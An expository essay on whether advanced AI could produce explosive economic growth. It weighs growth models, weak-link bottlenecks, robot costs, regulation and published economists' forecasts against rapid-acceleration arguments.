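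This can make growth much faster even if nobody invents anything new. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, doubling both workers and machines doubles output, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people invest. If an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain, it would have cost roughly $15,000 in hardware and electricity at 2023 prices. The condition then holds if people invest at least 20% of output, which is an ordinary rate. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computation, people would have to invest everything they produce. Hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, though, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

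The model leaves out robots, which could change its result. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. Adding that to the cost of every AI worker raises the required investment to 83% of output. Many AI workers would not need a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the result without robots applies only to desk work.

New ideas strengthen the loop. Growth models that treat ideas as a product of research imply that doubling all physical inputs, including those used in research, more than doubles output, because every worker and machine can use the same new idea. For the American economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling all these inputs would therefore multiply output by about 2.5, and growth would keep speeding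 up.

The 0.32 plays the same role as r, the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for AI research to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. A much lower value is enough in the whole economy because the numbers of machines and workers increase too. Even if scarce land or materials limit output, growth still accelerates as long as doubling workers and machines raises output by at least 60%.

Hanson reached a similar result in 2001 with a conventional model. In it, expensive machines at first do only the jobs they are best suited to, and later do most jobs. Economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, the rate at which computing capacity is improving.

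Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew a more cautious conclusion from a model that divides the economy into tasks. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in both production and research. But when machines do nearly everything, the few remaining tasks can hold growth down, because people need some of what every task produces, and the tasks that improve slowly come to account for most costs. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Live music, for example, becomes more expensive relative to recorded music because a quartet still needs four players.

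AI's effect on growth also depends on the order in which it takes over tasks. In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. A software intelligence explosion would begin with research, the less certain of the two routes to faster growth.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy brought these arguments together and defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Two accounts differ on what its best-known estimate refers to. Erdil and Besiroglu report a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time for such growth by 2100. If both are right, multiplying the two chances gives an overall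 chance of about one in ten. Replacing the chance of arrival with the 80% that LEAP's experts now give AGI this century would raise the overall chance to 24%.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They consider nine objections and judge five unlikely to block explosive growth and four very unlikely to. If, for example, "unlikely" means 15%, "very unlikely" means 5%, and the objections are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of them blocks it. They argue that the true chance is higher because the objections tend to fail together. For instance, if AI were very good at solving problems, it would probably find ways around several bottlenecks.

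### When a few tasks still need people

How much the remaining tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Take an economy with ten equally important tasks and one unit of work on each. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals of the ten amounts of work, so output starts at 1. Suppose AI does nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Their reciprocals fall to zero, the average falls to 0.1, and output rises to 10. If everyone who did those nine tasks moves to the tenth, that task gets ten units of work, the average falls to 0.01, and output rises to 100.

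A tenfold rise over thirty years is growth of about 8% a year, and a hundredfold rise is about 17%. Both would be extraordinary for the world economy, but neither is a productivity explosion. A hundredfold rise means growth of at least 30% a year only if it takes about 18 years or less. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, with thirty-year growth rates in brackets.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity | Rise in output if nobody moves | Rise in output if everyone moves |
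|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2-fold (2%) | 4-fold (5%) |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10-fold (8%) | 100-fold (17%) |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.7-fold (3%) | 27-fold (12%) |
| 1% | 0.5 | 100-fold (17%) | 10,000-fold (36%) |
| 1% | 0.3 | 7-fold (7%) | 720-fold (25%) |

The last column uses the formula that Tadepalli applied to AI research. The first row is the most relevant to human-level AI, which need not be able to do physical work. If physical work makes up about half of all tasks, unlimited thinking adds between 2% and 5% a year for thirty years. A productivity explosion would therefore also require either good robots or discoveries that make physical work much more productive.

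All these figures assume that AI can do an unlimited amount of work on the tasks it automates. If AI could add only nine times the present amount of work on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labor force. The large gains would therefore require many more chips or much more efficient software.

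Most of the acceleration can also come late. Suppose AI takes over 1% of the original tasks each year and all workers move to the remaining ones, again with an elasticity of 0.5. Output rises 2% in the first year, and growth averages 2.8% over the first fifty years, close to the world economy's current rate. Output rises 23% in the year when the share of original tasks done by people falls from 10% to 9%. Growth first passes 30% when that share falls from 8% to 7%, and output quadruples in the year it falls from 2% to 1%. Decades of ordinary growth during automation would therefore be weak evidence against an explosion at the end. The bottleneck remains, though, if the last few tasks are never automated.

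### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed case for slow acceleration. They call the tasks that limit output "weak links" and use an elasticity of 0.3, at the pessimistic end of the table. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in each period. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

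So machines have taken over almost half of all tasks since 1950, and growth has stayed ordinary. But Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later productivity growth would not have happened. Automation raises productivity by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster.

They then estimate how much unlimited output of some tasks would add to today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and unlimited software would raise total output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less if it is 0.3. They put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and unlimited amounts of it would raise total output by half if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less than a fifth if it is 0.3.

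These numbers are a good reason to doubt that superhuman programming alone would transform the economy. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out indirect effects, such as office workers moving to other jobs and unlimited scientific thinking improving how we build houses and treat disease. Those effects are the main reason to expect rapid growth from an intelligence explosion.

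Jones and Tonetti's full model does include new ideas, and automation speeds up research as well as production. They run it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

- **As in private business since 1950.** Machines gain on people by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.
- **As in the computer industry.** Machines gain 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

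In the slower case, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although this takes far longer than a century. This long-run rate is extremely sensitive to Φ, a measure of feedback. It equals Φn ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti's Φ is 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, at 0.97 it would be 32%, and above 1 growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth instead eventually falls to about 0.5%, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slower case, these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so present growth figures don't show which one the economy is on.

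The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic". If the resulting estimate of the speed of automation is twice the true value, the advantage of machines in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, which did not happen, so its date of 2060 is better read as forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers have.

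Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than either simulation allows. The post quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the fast case, compared with 9.6% in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, so the results are still changing. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes, but both rely on the past performance of machines, and neither represents an intelligence explosion.

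Davidson and colleagues start from recent trends in AI instead, and their results are far more dramatic. In their model, advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Either feedback loop alone might be too weak to overcome diminishing returns, but together they can overcome them. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

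Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough. The two models differ on that pace, which Jones and Tonetti estimate from seventy years of machinery and Davidson and colleagues from a few years of AI. The doubts Ord raised about AI research apply even more strongly to the singularity itself, since a round of economic feedback may include building a factory. The six-year figure is best read as an indication of how fast growth could begin to climb under those assumptions.

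### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less. If the technological progress of the century after 1925 had taken ten years, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare how fast research effort grows with how fast it would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Human research effort increases by about 4% a year, or fiftyfold in a century. Making the same progress in a decade would take more than a fiftyfold increase, because research effort is less productive when more of it is done in parallel. They calculate that effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year.

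AI could supply much more than that. In early 2025, they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI systems doing research 25-fold a year. Even in their conservative case, where training runs stop growing and software doesn't improve itself, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

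Slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, are the obvious difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers could reuse old data, run simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the most informative experiments. To allow for these delays, they multiply the required effort by a further ten, and the effort they project is still well above that.

They also argue that progress depends on the average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of it in medicine. For economic growth, this is the weakest part of the case, because it supports a burst of discoveries better than a matching rise in output. If the tasks that improve least limit total output, a century of progress in mathematics does little for an economy short of housing and hospital care.

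Even taken literally, a century of technological progress in a decade would fall a little short of a productivity explosion. Technology has raised income per person in rich countries by about 2% a year, which compounds to a sevenfold rise over a century. A sevenfold rise in ten years would be growth of about 22% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a second stage to go further. Once robots can mine, build and assemble, they can make more robots and the factories that produce them. The price of robots is a major obstacle, but solar panels are an encouraging precedent. Panels have become more than 200 times cheaper since 1976 while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, a fall in price of about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, they would become ten times cheaper after cumulative production grew about 150-fold. That is plausible for a product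 still made in small numbers, but factories would have to grow a great deal first.

### Construction, regulation and human preferences

If an economy grows at 30% a year, the owners of a power station that takes four years to build must order it for an economy almost three times as large as the current one. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth in their model only slightly. They add that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so 30% would be only twice the fastest rate on record. But China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere and built much of its industry with equipment and expertise from richer countries, which the whole world can't do.

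Land and energy set a more distant limit. Only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is urban or built up. Even if each unit of output always needed as much built-up land as it does today, output could rise 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% growth. Energy would allow even more growth. These natural limits would eventually end a productivity explosion but would not prevent one from starting.

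Governments could slow growth by restricting AI or by requiring people to supervise it in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because a country that loosened them would gain wealth and military power. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smuggling defeated the bans, and the government repealed them by the 1840s.

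The English case is evidence that it is hard to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a country can require human doctors, drivers or judges at home. Such a rule needs no international agreement, and if the task is a weak link, the rule can hold back much more than its own industry. Regulation seems more likely to delay and dampen rapid growth than Erdil and Besiroglu think, although permanent limits in every major economy would be hard to maintain.

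Some customers will also prefer to have people do the work. Chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades, yet audiences still pay to watch human tournaments, and many patients may prefer a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that such preferences might cover 5–10% of present tasks. With an elasticity of about 0.7, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. If people instead keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is one third, output would rise only eightfold, and growth would average 30% a year only if that rise took less than eight years. The objection therefore has some force if these preferences are both widespread and hard to satisfy in other ways.

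### What economists expect

Published forecasts for the next decade are mostly far lower. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1% over ten years. He thinks most tasks that AI can affect either have low value or cannot yet be automated reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

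The two estimates use similar methods but differ tenfold, which is a reason to distrust both. More importantly, Acemoglu's figure is for the adoption of AI with roughly the abilities of early language models. It is evidence that such systems would change growth very little, but it does not cover AI that could do nearly all intellectual work.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put that question to 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the median forecast in every group was annual American growth of 2.5%, above the 1.7% to 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

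Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching them on cost and reliability. In that scenario, economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the median across all experts was around 4%. Over 25 years, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 27% larger. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of that drop to AI.

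This is the most direct expert evidence on the last step of the argument, and it weighs strongly against a productivity explosion. It doesn't rule one out, since the median could be 3.5% even if a fifth of respondents expected 30%. Answers varied much more under rapid progress. The scenario described what AI could do, and respondents had to allow for slow adoption and for tasks that AI still could not perform.

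Economists' doubts about rapid growth are only partly doubts about AI progress. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more because of their views on the economic effects of very capable AI than because of their views on how soon it would arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the same divide largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth.

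The economists' reasons included past technologies, slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. These are good reasons to expect the first years after human-level AI to disappoint enthusiasts, but they are weaker support for a 2050 forecast if robots can do most physical work by then, because no past technology replaced workers so broadly. A central estimate of 3.5% seems too low for that world, while Erdil and Besiroglu give too little weight to the last few tasks when they put even odds on 30% growth.

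### What the data show so far

AI has not yet clearly raised national productivity. In March 2026 Karger and colleagues judged that its effect on the whole economy was still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. The clearest signs were in the job market, but they conflicted. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link between the decline and employers' adoption of AI.

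Official statistics may miss some of the benefit because they count free services poorly, but this error has been small in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. An error of that size would be too small to conceal a productivity explosion.

Ordinary variation in productivity growth could also easily hide a modest effect. If growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, a lasting gain of 0.7 points, as Aghion and Bunel predict, would take about eight years to stand out clearly. A gain of ten points would be obvious in the first year.
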